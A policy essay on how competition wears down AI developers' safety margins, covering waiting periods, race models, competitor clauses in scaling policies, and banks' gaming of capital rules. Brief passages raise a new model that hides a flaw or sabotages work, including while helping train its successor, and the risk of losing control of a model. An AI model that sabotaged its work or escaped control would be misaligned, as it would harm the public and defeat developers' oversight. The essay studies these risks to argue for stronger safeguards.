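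They may have been right, because 14 days is very short when a serious evaluation can take a month. Researchers could be using the model before its testers had finished. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate. He assumes that once AI starts to improve itself rapidly, six more generations of models would complete the process, so the 14-day waits would total 12 weeks.

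Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Even if each day of waiting still added 2.1 days of delay, delaying superintelligence by one year would require a wait of nearly six months.

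This is a strong objection to using the wait to slow progress, though it depends on the forecasting model. It is a weaker objection to using the wait for inspection, because a new model that has a hidden flaw or sabotages its work can do lasting damage by helping to train its successor. Sixty days of testing before it helps with that training would be useful even if superintelligence arrived only four months later.

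Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's proposal a step in the right direction but wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. They disagree mainly about how long it takes to make AI safe. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it. Lifland expects safety to take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. If so, no waiting period that one country imposes alone could be long enough.

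### Whether the wait should lengthen

A fixed wait holds research back more as progress speeds up. During the wait, researchers have to use an older model, which falls further behind the frontier when progress is faster. The table shows this gap in effective compute at one, two and three times the baseline pace.

| Growth in effective compute per year | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
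| 9x | 1.1x | 1.4x | 1.7x |
| 81x | 1.2x | 2.1x | 3.0x |
| 729x | 1.3x | 3.0x | 5.1x |

Testers don't get the same benefit. They still have 60 days, while each new model may be a bigger step beyond the last one they understood. The wait should therefore lengthen, but it should depend more on the size of the step than on the pace of progress. A developer that releases a slightly improved model every month needs less time for each than one that saves up a year of progress for a single launch. A fixed wait gives both the same time, which encourages developers to release fewer models with larger improvements.

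A regulator could instead require 60 days for every doubling of effective compute since the last model that completed its wait. A model with 4x the effective compute would wait 120 days. If waits could not overlap, the effective compute of the models that developers use for research could double only about six times a year, or grow about 68x. At the baseline pace of 9x a year, a doubling takes 115 days, so developers would have little trouble complying. At 81x, the doubled rate in Anthropic's threshold, a doubling takes 58 days, so the rule would just begin to slow them down.

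A regulator would need a trustworthy measure of effective compute to apply this rule, and developers would dispute every doubling. The rule would also hurt developers most when competition was closest. A company facing a 120-day wait with a rival 30 days behind would have an obvious reason to break the rule, so enforcement would require inspectors inside the company who could see which models its researchers were using.

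## How competition wears margins down

Developers that would all prefer to be careful can still push one another into thin margins.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) explains how with a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. The level of care is also the probability that the team's AI is safe, so a winner that chose 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. But care slows a team down. Each team's score is its capability minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins.

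A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if any team causes a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival wins safely. At an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, and at 0.5 it is half as good as winning.

Suppose two teams with an enmity of 0.5 know that their capabilities are 0.9 and 0.7. If the leader took full care, the second team could win with care of just under 0.8, which is better for it than the 0.5 it would get if the leader won. So the leader has to cut its care to 0.4, where the second team no longer gains by overtaking. To win then, the second team would have to cut its own care below 0.2, and it gets 0.2 by letting the leader win. At the leader's level of care, the risk of disaster is 60%. In general, the leader's care equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05, care falls to 0.1 and the risk rises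 to 90%.

The calculation is different if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose each capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Cutting care by 0.01 then raises a team's chance of winning by about 0.01, however many rivals it has. The cut only harms the team if it wins, which happens half the time with two teams but a tenth of the time with ten. The expected harm from cutting care therefore falls as the number of teams grows. Each team settles on a level of care equal to 1 divided by the product of the number of teams and the enmity, again capped at 1.

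The table gives the risk of disaster under these assumptions. When teams know their capabilities, the figure is an average over all possible leads.

| Teams | Enmity 0.5, capabilities unknown | Enmity 0.5, capabilities known | Enmity 1, capabilities unknown | Enmity 1, capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 42% | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 33% | 53% | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 80% | 83% |
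| 10 | 80% | 82% | 90% | 91% |

Knowledge of the teams' capabilities raises the risk because a leader that sees a rival just behind takes almost no care, and close races are more common than wide leads. The risk is lower if skill matters more than haste. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, teams that didn't know them would take twice as much care, up to the maximum.

These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single race with one winner. Real developers release a new AI model every few months, several of them sell at once, and customers avoid ones that misbehave. Two pressures in the model still seem real. A developer with a narrow lead has little room for care, and each extra competitor reduces what a developer loses by taking less care.

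In the model, knowledge about capabilities is dangerous, but knowing how careful a rival is can help, because it lets the teams check that an agreement is being kept. A supervisor might therefore publish how much of its safety margin a developer used but keep the capabilities of the developer's unreleased models confidential.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and unknown capabilities, each team chooses a care level of 0.5 and has a 25% chance of winning safely. If both took full care, each would have a 50% chance, so both have good reason to want an agreement to do so. But a team that secretly cut its care level to 0.82 would raise its own chance to 54% and lower the other's to 34%.

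### Competition among banks and among regulators

*Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) describes a similar pressure on banks. A bank that expects good profits for years has a lot to lose if it fails, so it lends prudently. Competition for deposits forces banks to pay savers more, which lowers those future profits and gives banks less reason to lend prudently.

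Suppose a prudent bank earns 2 a year, which makes its future profits worth 20 at an interest rate of 10%. It could instead gamble for one year on loans that earn 6 with a probability of 80% and otherwise ruin it. At the end of the year, prudence is worth 2 + 20 = 22 and the gamble 0.8 × (6 + 20) = 20.8, so the bank stays prudent. If competition lowers its profit by 1 a year in either case, its future profits are worth only 10. Prudence is then worth 1 + 10 = 11 and the gamble 0.8 × (5 + 10) = 12, so the bank gambles.

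A capital requirement helps because the owners lose their capital too if the bank fails. In this example, more than 5 units of capital would make the bank prudent again. But capital costs more than deposits, so the requirement itself reduces future profits. If each unit costs an extra 0.05 a year, the bank needs more than 11. Hellmann and colleagues therefore argue for combining capital requirements with limits on deposit rates.

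Economists disagree about how general this effect is. In *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, Boyd and De Nicoló (2005) argue that banks with little competition charge higher interest, and that borrowers then take bigger risks to cover it. That argument has no obvious counterpart in AI, but the argument that competition encourages risk-taking does, since a developer that expects to lead its market for years has more to lose from a catastrophe than one that expects a rival to overtake it soon. A safety requirement that makes one company lose its market position could make that company more reckless, which is a good reason to impose the requirement on every company at once.

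Regulators compete too. In *Competition among regulators and credit market integration* (2006), Dell'Ariccia and Marquez consider two countries whose banks lend in the same market. A regulator that raises its capital requirement makes its own banks safer but gives the other country's banks an advantage. Each regulator therefore sets a lower standard than the two would choose together. A joint regulator would solve this, but a country that cares more about its banks' profits may refuse to join, so agreement is easier between countries with similar priorities.

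The first Basel accord, in July 1988, was meant to address both problems. It required international banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. The Basel Committee wanted to strengthen the international banking system and to reduce unequal competition between banks from different countries. American banks had complained about Japanese rivals that operated with less capital. In early 1987 American and British regulators had proposed their own common standard, which banks from other countries might have had to meet in New York and London. That prospect made a wider agreement more attractive to Japan.

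An AI agreement could start the same way, with the few governments whose markets matter most to developers. Until there is an agreement, each developer decides for itself how to respond when a rival is less careful, and several have stated in their scaling policies how they would respond.

### From refusing the excuse to allowing it

Anthropic's first scaling policy, in September 2023, ruled out rivals' conduct as an excuse for weaker safeguards. It measured a model's danger against what people could do without advanced AI. Anthropic could therefore relax safeguards if dangerous information became easier to find, but not if the information came from another company's language model. A footnote explained that if other models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to."

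The policy committed Anthropic to pause training whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic could loosen the policy substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would then consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible.

By version 2.2, in May 2025, Anthropic had changed its position on rivals. In another footnote, it said it might lower its own requirements if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, because this would add only a little to the risk. It would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act. The company didn't promise to stay safer than the competitor, and it could invoke the clause based on a forecast about one rival. It still promised to pause training if a new model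 became as capable as one that needed stronger security than Anthropic had.

OpenAI had published a stricter clause a month earlier. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released or developed a highly capable system without comparable ones. It must also meet three further conditions:

- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
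- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change;
- its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to back this up.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the clause as a response to changes at the frontier. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. Its conditions are still better than those in Anthropic's footnote, because OpenAI must wait for the rival to act and must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

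The framework also lets competitors' conduct affect deployment decisions in a less conspicuous way. Before each deployment, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. One factor it considers is the baseline risk from other companies' models. A careless rival could therefore influence an ordinary launch decision without triggering the public acknowledgement. The group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, argue that the framework guarantees no mitigation. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

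In version 3.0 of its scaling policy, released in February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause regardless of what others did with commitments that depend on competitors. It will delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors can make a strong case for their own safety. It will also make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard that clearly reduces risk and costs no more to adopt, though it won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

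Version 3.0 does have stricter procedures for arguments based on competitors. If Anthropic thinks the industry's total risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors'. The report must also describe how the comparison affected the decision and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on policy changes, must approve the report. Under the 2025 version, Anthropic only had to consult the trust.

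### Marginal risk as a ratchet

All these clauses except the first rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what rivals' models already pose. Marginal risk is sometimes the right measure. If anyone can download an unprotected model that explains how to carry out an attack, a filter on an equally capable model won't stop many attackers.

But when every developer reasons this way, each one's safeguards depend on how weak the others' are. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models without filters. Each can truthfully say that adding a filter alone would achieve nothing, because attackers would use the other company's model. Neither company is wrong about the facts, but both go without a safeguard that would work if they both adopted it, since attackers would then have no unfiltered model to use.

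The baseline for judging added risk also rises with each addition. Suppose five developers each allow themselves to raise the industry's total risk by up to 10% at a time. If each uses the full allowance once, total risk reaches 1.6 times its original level. After three rounds it reaches 4.2 times, even though each step was small relative to the existing risk. A developer that measured its risk against a fixed historical baseline would notice the increase.

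OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival prevents the worst of this, because a developer that obeys such a rule can't become the least careful. Developers with the rule could still all drop to just above the level of a company without one, and follow it down if it loosened further. The condition doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards when the rival improves, so a temporary lapse at one company could leave OpenAI's safeguards permanently lower. It is also hard to judge which company is "more protective" when one has better filters and the other has better security.

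The argument that a developer adds little risk if its competitors are already taking the same risk is weakest for accidents. A second unprotected model may add little to the risk of misuse, because an attacker needs only one. But if five developers each run an independent 1% risk a year of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one of them does is about 4.9% a year, and each developer adds nearly a full percentage point. Theft also adds risk if the stolen model can do something the others can't. A competitor clause could reasonably cover some kinds of misuse, but it should exclude loss of control.

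### Anthropic's case for dropping the pause

The case for version 3.0 starts from the premise that the public cares about the total risk from AI, not whether one company contributed to it. If Anthropic paused alone and less careful developers took the lead, it would have kept its promise but left the world in more danger. It would also have lost the revenue, researchers and frontier models that its safety research depends on.

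Anthropic also found that the old policy depended on evidence it couldn't get. It had hoped that governments and other developers would be persuaded to act when a model crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic could add safeguards based on such evidence, but it could hardly ask the whole industry to stop.

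Some of the later safeguards may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, which describes the highest level of security as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. A company that promised to pause until it reached that level might never be able to resume. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, and nobody outside could have stopped it. It says it restructured the policy openly instead because loose definitions would have defeated the purpose.

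A company at the frontier can improve how others behave. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and laws in California, New York and the EU now require something similar. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and gives recruitment as an example. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

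This argument is serious because a promise that would cause the outcome it was meant to prevent is a bad one, and withdrawing it before it applies is better than breaking it afterwards.

### The critics' case

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the company's decision in February to drop the unilateral pause. The signers range from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by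 24 November, according to the centre's newsletter *AISN #86* (2026).

The timing of the February decision supports the critics, because by its own account Anthropic dropped the promise to pause before the situation it feared had arisen. Such a promise is most valuable just before a company would have to keep it, because that is when executives most want to be free of it. The promise also gave staff something definite to appeal to. Any developer can use Anthropic's argument, since each tends to think of itself as more responsible than its competitors. If they all use it, nobody pauses.

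Another weakness in Anthropic's argument is that it treats rivals' behaviour as given, when part of that behaviour is a response to Anthropic. In the race model, with an enmity of 1 and unknown capabilities, three teams each choose a care level of 0.33. If one withdraws, the other two raise theirs to 0.5. A careful team that stays therefore has to make up for the pressure it puts on the others. If the other two stayed at 0.33 and the careful team won one race in three, it would need a care level of about 0.83 to match the effect of withdrawing. Only an unusually capable team could win that often while going so slowly.

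The model leaves out the good that a careful company does by publishing research and supporting regulation, and the possibility that the company's staff and chips would move to a rival if it withdrew. So it doesn't show that Anthropic should withdraw, though it does suggest that being somewhat safer than its competitors isn't enough to justify staying at the frontier.

Events since February have weakened both sides of the argument. OpenAI paused part of its training in August and cancelled a model in September without losing its place among the leaders, so a company can evidently survive a short unilateral pause. Anthropic then paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 30 November 2026). This counts against the claim that a company without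 a binding promise will never stop. But Anthropic's pause applies to release, and a lead in unreleased models still puts pressure on rivals.

It is also easier to reverse than a policy. On 2 December Anthropic still listed the July version of its scaling policy as current, so the measures it announced in November are not part of the policy. Amodei hopes to formalise them over time.

The critics seem right that Anthropic gave up more than its argument required. The argument supports replacing an unconditional pause with one that applies when competitors accept the same terms. Version 3.0 has a similar provision, but Anthropic must first find strong evidence about every relevant competitor, and it judges the evidence itself. It could instead have named the competitors and the terms, and promised to pause if they signed.

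### Matching rules

A matching rule removes the advantage of being less careful. In the two-team agreement above, cutting care to 0.82 raised a team's chance of a safe win from 50% to 54%. If the other team noticed at once and did the same, each team's chance would be only 41%, so neither would gain by breaking the agreement.

But carrying out this threat when someone cheats would make the world more dangerous, including for people outside the two companies. A better rule would hold companies to the higher margin, as bank authorities do when they apply another country's higher buffer rate to their own banks' loans there. For AI, a government could require every developer that sells in its market to keep the local safety margin, wherever it trains its models. A company would then gain no advantage in that market by moving abroad. The rule would not cover a model that a developer used only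 for its own research in another country, though a race may be most dangerous when models are used this way.

Anthropic's promise to try to match better safeguards is voluntary. It would be stronger with a deadline. For example, Anthropic could be required to adopt a better safeguard within six months or explain to an outside reviewer why it can't.

### Commitments that bind once rivals sign

A developer could sign a commitment that takes effect only when enough others have signed. Signing early would then not put it at a disadvantage, and nobody could accuse it of accepting limits alone. Governments did this with the Paris Agreement on climate change, which came into force once at least 55 parties, responsible for at least 55% of global emissions, had joined. An AI agreement could take effect once developers that control, say, 80% of the computing power used to train frontier models had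 signed.

It is hard to decide how many developers must sign before the agreement takes effect. If every developer has to sign, one holdout can block it. If a few are enough, a developer outside the agreement may catch up, and the signatories will want to leave. Chinese developers are the obvious problem, since none appeared on METR's list of companies with scaling policies. An agreement that needs 60% of developers and lasts a year is probably better than one that needs all of them and never starts, provided a signatory can leave only after an independent body confirms that a non-signatory has caught up.

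American developers have shown that they will sign a joint agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight and adds that the White House was considering making the accord binding.

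The accord gets rivals to sign at the same time but doesn't hold them to it. It could still be a start. If the government made audits compulsory, each company could be more confident that the others were keeping their safeguards, and a conditional commitment depends on that confidence. The government would probably also have to approve any agreement to delay launches, because competition law generally forbids rivals from coordinating their output.

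### Outside approval and a fixed delay

A company could adopt these two remedies immediately because they need no cooperation from rivals. The first is to let someone else decide whether the company may loosen its policy. The trust's approval under version 3.0 partly does this, but it covers only risk reports that rely heavily on marginal risk. The board decides on changes to the policy itself and only has to consult the trust, so a company could avoid the stricter procedure by rewriting the policy first.

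A stronger rule would require a public authority, or a body the company can't dismiss, to approve any change that reduces a margin. The company would have to show that a rival had acted, that the reduction covered only the affected danger, and that it would end when the rival improved. An outsider may be slow or badly informed, and approving a request is easier than refusing it when the company says it will otherwise fall behind, but an outsider has no financial stake in the launch.

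The second remedy is a delay between announcing a looser policy and applying it. Anthropic's rules have moved slightly in the wrong direction. In 2025 the company promised to publish a new version before any changes took effect, but since version 3.0 it may publish on the day they take effect. California's law is weaker still, because it gives a developer 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and the reasons for the change.

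If looser rules took effect only after 90 days, a company couldn't use them to win the current race. A company alarmed by a rival's launch last week could still change its rules, but its testers would have three months to examine the model under the old ones before the change applied. Tighter rules should apply at once. A real emergency might justify an exception to the delay, and Anthropic's 2023 clause is a good template because it required a desperate situation, consultation with governments and a public explanation.

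Either remedy fails if the company can remove it the same way it can remove the margin. A delay has to apply to any decision to abolish it, and a company should write it into a document that executives can't change alone, such as its corporate charter or a contract with its customers. A law would be better, because it would also cover rivals.

### Money for a pause

A company that can't afford to pause will find reasons why it doesn't need to. Anthropic promised in 2023 to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, but version 2.2 of its scaling policy no longer lists this among its governance commitments. In that version, Anthropic promised instead to rehearse pausing and to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" that pauses might happen. Version 3.0 lists neither promise.

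The reserve needed to survive a pause need not be enormous. Suppose a developer takes in $5 billion a month, spends $6 billion, and can't cut its spending during a pause because it has already committed to its data centres. If it loses 5% of its revenue each month as customers leave, a six-month pause costs it $4.8 billion in sales, on top of the $6 billion shortfall it would have had anyway. It would need about $11 billion in reserve, and perhaps twice that if customers come back slowly.

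Under the Basel III banking rules, a large bank must hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of severe withdrawals. An AI supervisor could similarly require a developer to show that it could pay its staff and suppliers for six months without training or launching a new model.

However, a reserve removes only the financial excuse for not pausing. Anthropic's $131 billion would probably pay for a long pause, but the company still argues that stopping alone would be a mistake. A reserve matters more to smaller developers and those with heavy debts, which might otherwise have to choose between launching a model and going bankrupt. The leading companies fear losing their position, which a reserve can't restore.

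## How banks gamed thresholds and what supervisors changed

Even when a rule binds every competitor, each has a reason to look for the cheapest way to comply. Banks have done this with capital rules in four main ways. They shrink for the day a supervisor measures them, use models that make their loans look safer, stay just below the size at which stricter rules begin, or move business into companies the rules don't cover. Much of this is legal, and a bank that refrains can lose business to one that doesn't.

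### Shrinking for the reporting date

Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that collapsed in September 2008, borrowed heavily through repos. In a repo, a bank sells securities for cash and agrees to buy them back, often the next day. This is in effect a secured loan and is normally accounted for as one, so the securities stay on the bank's balance sheet. Munyan (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets*, explains how Lehman avoided this treatment with a programme called Repo 105. Lehman accepted a relatively high discount of 5% on the securities, which let it record the deal as a sale even though it still had to buy them back.

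Just before the end of a quarter, Lehman sold securities and used the cash to repay other debts, then borrowed again to buy the securities back a few days later. If a firm with 1,000 of assets and 40 of equity does this with 100 of securities, its reported assets fall from 25 times its equity to 22.5 times. The examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy found that the firm had removed about $50 billion from its balance sheet in this way at the end of each of the first two quarters of 2008.

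Banks can get a similar result without an accounting trick by actually selling assets and buying them back later. Munyan studied confidential daily records of a $1.7 trillion part of the American repo market from July 2008 to July 2014. Dealers owned by foreign banks cut their borrowing by an average of $170 billion before each quarter-end and then restored it. That was about 10% of the market and more than twice the fall during the turmoil of 2008. To check whether lenders were withdrawing their cash, Munyan also compared dealers that borrowed from the same lender, and found that the dealers were responsible. Foreign dealers with more leverage in one quarter cut their borrowing more at the end of the next.

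The dealers also disrupted trading for others by selling bonds heavily in the last days of each quarter and buying them back days later. Money market funds, which lend to the dealers, were left with about $20 billion they couldn't invest until the Federal Reserve began to take such cash in September 2013.

American banks hardly took part. They had to report their average for the quarter as well as the figure on the last day, while foreign banks reported only the last day. Munyan thinks this is probably the main reason for the difference, though other rules also differed between the two groups. The New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics likewise found that euro area and Swiss banks withdrew from the market around quarter-ends, while activity by banks from elsewhere changed little.

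The surcharge for the largest banks gives them a similar reason to shrink at the end of the year. It depends on a score that measures each bank's share of worldwide banking activity, and it mostly rises in steps of half a percentage point. If a bank has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and a score of 235, and the surcharge is half a point lower for scores below 230, cutting its measured activity by 2.5% for one day lowers its capital requirement by $5 billion for a year.

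Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (*Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*) found that large EU banks shrank enough at year-end to lower or escape their surcharges, mainly by cutting derivatives and dealings with other financial firms. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (*Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, 2022) found stronger effects at banks with more to gain. In a worldwide sample, Pliszka and Schlam (*Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, 2025) found that banks on the surcharge list cut the activities that count toward the surcharge about twice as much as other banks did, then reversed the cuts early the next year. The pattern was strongest among listed banks near a threshold between surcharge levels.

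Window-dressing by a few banks can change every bank's requirement, because the score is a share of the total (Naylor 2024). Banks that don't shrink can therefore also face higher requirements.

### Averages in place of single dates

Using an average makes the trick much harder. A bank that shrinks for only ten of 250 trading days has to shrink by 62.5% on those days to lower its average by 2.5%. Honest banks mostly just have to keep more records.

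In 2024, the Basel Committee proposed basing the surcharge on averages. Its research attributed around half of the year-end contractions to window-dressing, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*. Three industry associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, replied that the evidence was not robust. They are partly right, since some of the year-end decline is ordinary business. But several teams using different data found the biggest cuts where banks had the most to gain, which a seasonal lull wouldn't explain.

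Progress has been slow, and the Basel Committee still used year-end data for its 2025 assessment. In late 2024 the European Central Bank observed that euro area banks reported their leverage ratios for repo business at quarter-end while American banks reported daily averages, in a passage that the news site Finadium picked up from the Financial Times. Munyan had described the same difference nine years earlier. Averages seem to work well where supervisors use them, but European banks could keep window-dressing in an American market because their own supervisors hadn't adopted averaging.

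### Models that make loans look safer

A bank that uses its own models needs less capital when those models estimate a lower chance of default. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) offers an unusually clean test of whether this affects the estimates. Of the 1,603 German banks in the data, 45 applied to use their own models after 2007. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time over several years, so until approval was complete, a bank's estimates affected its capital requirement in some portfolios and not in others.

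A firm that borrowed from two of these banks could have a loan in each kind of portfolio. Both banks estimated the chance that the firm would default within a year, but the estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29% lower than those that didn't, which reduced the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5%. The banks seem to have known that the loans with lower estimates weren't safer, because they charged at least as much interest on them. If they had used actual default rates for all the loans under the new approach, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%.

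Behn, Haselmann and Vig don't accuse the banks of fraud. Banks' risk estimates for existing customers didn't suddenly fall when a portfolio switched to the new approach. Banks underestimated risk most in loans made after the reform, and in portfolios where they could estimate more of the inputs themselves. Many banks had over 100 models with thousands of parameters, so they could reach a low estimate through a long series of defensible choices, and their supervisor had examined and approved the models. Banks that used the models also increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, so the low estimates helped them gain market share.

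American evidence suggests that banks do this more when they are short of capital. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) compared risk estimates from 15 banks that had lent jointly to the same borrowers. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, and estimates of the chance of default differed by up to 1 percentage point. In the 2014 draft, Plosser and Santos calculated that this could change risk-weighted assets on a typical loan by 33%, but slides for the study give a reduction of up to 20%, which is the safer figure.

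The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), confirms that thinly capitalised banks' risk estimates matched the interest they charged less well than other banks' estimates did. Greater optimism alone would not explain this, because an optimistic bank's estimates should still match the interest it charges.

Banks also under-report their trading risk. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted the days on which large banks lost more than their models had predicted, using 497 quarterly observations from 2002 to 2013. An accurate model would average 0.63 such misses a quarter. The banks averaged 0.54 over the whole period, but 0.09 before the financial crisis and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. After a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more misses in the next quarter.

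The crisis might have damaged weak banks' models and their equity at the same time. To check, Begley and colleagues used the backtesting multiplier, which first rises at the fifth miss in a year and rises most there. A bank just past the fifth miss has less to lose from further misses than a bank just short of it, though its model is probably no worse. Banks just past the fifth miss had almost five times as many misses in the following quarter as banks just short of it. Under-reporting also increased when the whole financial system was under stress. A bank that under-reports saves capital immediately and faces the penalty only later, if at all, so the penalty deters it least when capital is scarce.

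Banks can inflate the capital side of the ratio too. In *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, Mosk, Ongena and colleagues studied a 2011 exercise that required European banks to raise their ratios. Many reported more capital by reducing the deductions that the rules require, without adding equity or cutting risk. The amounts varied widely between countries, which suggests that some national authorities tolerated this from their own banks.

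### The output floor

The Basel Committee's main response was the output floor, which stops a bank from counting its risk-weighted assets at less than 72.5% of the rulebook figure. The floor limits what a bank can gain from a low estimate, though it doesn't make the models more accurate.

In the German figures, the banks' requirement was about 57% of what actual default rates implied. If the rulebook's weights had given the correct figure, a floor set at 72.5% of it would have closed a little over a third of the gap. That may overstate the effect, because the floor applies to a bank's total, so the bank can offset loans whose risk it understates with others on which its models are stricter than the floor.

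It is too early to say how well the floor works, because authorities are introducing it gradually. In the EU it began at 50% in 2025, is 55% in 2026 and will reach 72.5% in 2030. At 55%, it would not have affected the German banks in this example.

The floor also requires a bank with very safe loans to hold more capital than their risk requires. This gives the bank a reason to replace them with riskier loans that carry the same rulebook weight and pay more interest.

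The largest American banks already calculate their ratios twice, once with standard weights and once with their own models, and must meet the requirement both ways. Federal regulators proposed in March 2026 to replace this with a single calculation. In the speech *Capital Rules for the Real Economy*, Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argues that the duplication is a burden without a matching benefit. For trading risk, however, the proposal would let banks use their own models more widely than the Basel standard does, where the data are good enough. The evidence from Begley and colleagues is a reason to be careful about allowing this wider use.

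### The leverage ratio as a second measure

A bank can't improve its leverage ratio by lowering its risk estimates, because the ratio doesn't use them. Suppose a bank has 1,000 of assets with an average risk weight of 40%, and must hold capital equal to 9% of risk-weighted assets, or 36. If new models reduce the average weight to 30%, the requirement falls to 27. But under a minimum leverage ratio of 3%, the bank still needs 30. It therefore saves 6 of capital instead of 9, and lowering its estimates further would save nothing more.

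The leverage ratio limited one kind of gaming but encouraged another, because it treats a government bond and a speculative loan alike. When it becomes the stricter of the two rules, a bank can comply with the least loss of profit by dropping safe, low-margin business such as repos. This is one reason repo borrowing falls at quarter-end in countries that measure the leverage ratio on a single day.

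In late 2025 American regulators loosened the leverage requirement for the largest banks. At the group level, they replaced a fixed buffer of 2 percentage points above the 3% minimum with one equal to half of the bank's surcharge under the international method. Bowman describes the change as restoring the ratio to its role as a backstop. That is a fair aim, since a leverage requirement that is usually stricter than the risk-based requirements pushes banks towards risk. But lowering it also lets banks' estimates of risk fall further before the backstop takes effect.

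### Testing models on the same loans

Supervisors can also ask several banks to assess the same borrowers. When the Basel Committee did this with 32 large banks in 2013, it found that differences in their estimates could move some banks' capital ratios by as much as 2 percentage points from a 10% benchmark. Most were within 1 point.

Real loans that several banks share can serve the same purpose. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) compared nine large American banks' risk estimates for shared loans. The estimates differed substantially, but only a few banks' estimates were consistently higher or lower than the rest. A supervisor could therefore use such a comparison to identify, with little effort, the few banks that need a closer look.

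Comparing banks' risk estimates is less useful for setting requirements, because if every bank understates risk, the typical estimate is too low as well. Plosser and Santos also warn that banks that know they are being compared may report what they expect other banks to report instead of what they believe. Loans shared by several banks are a better test than hypothetical loans because each bank has its own money at stake, but only certain kinds of large loan are shared.

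### Staying below a size threshold

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applied stricter rules to American banks above certain sizes. At $10 billion of assets, a bank came under a new consumer regulator, had to run its own stress tests and lost about half of its income from each debit card payment. At $50 billion, it faced much closer federal supervision.

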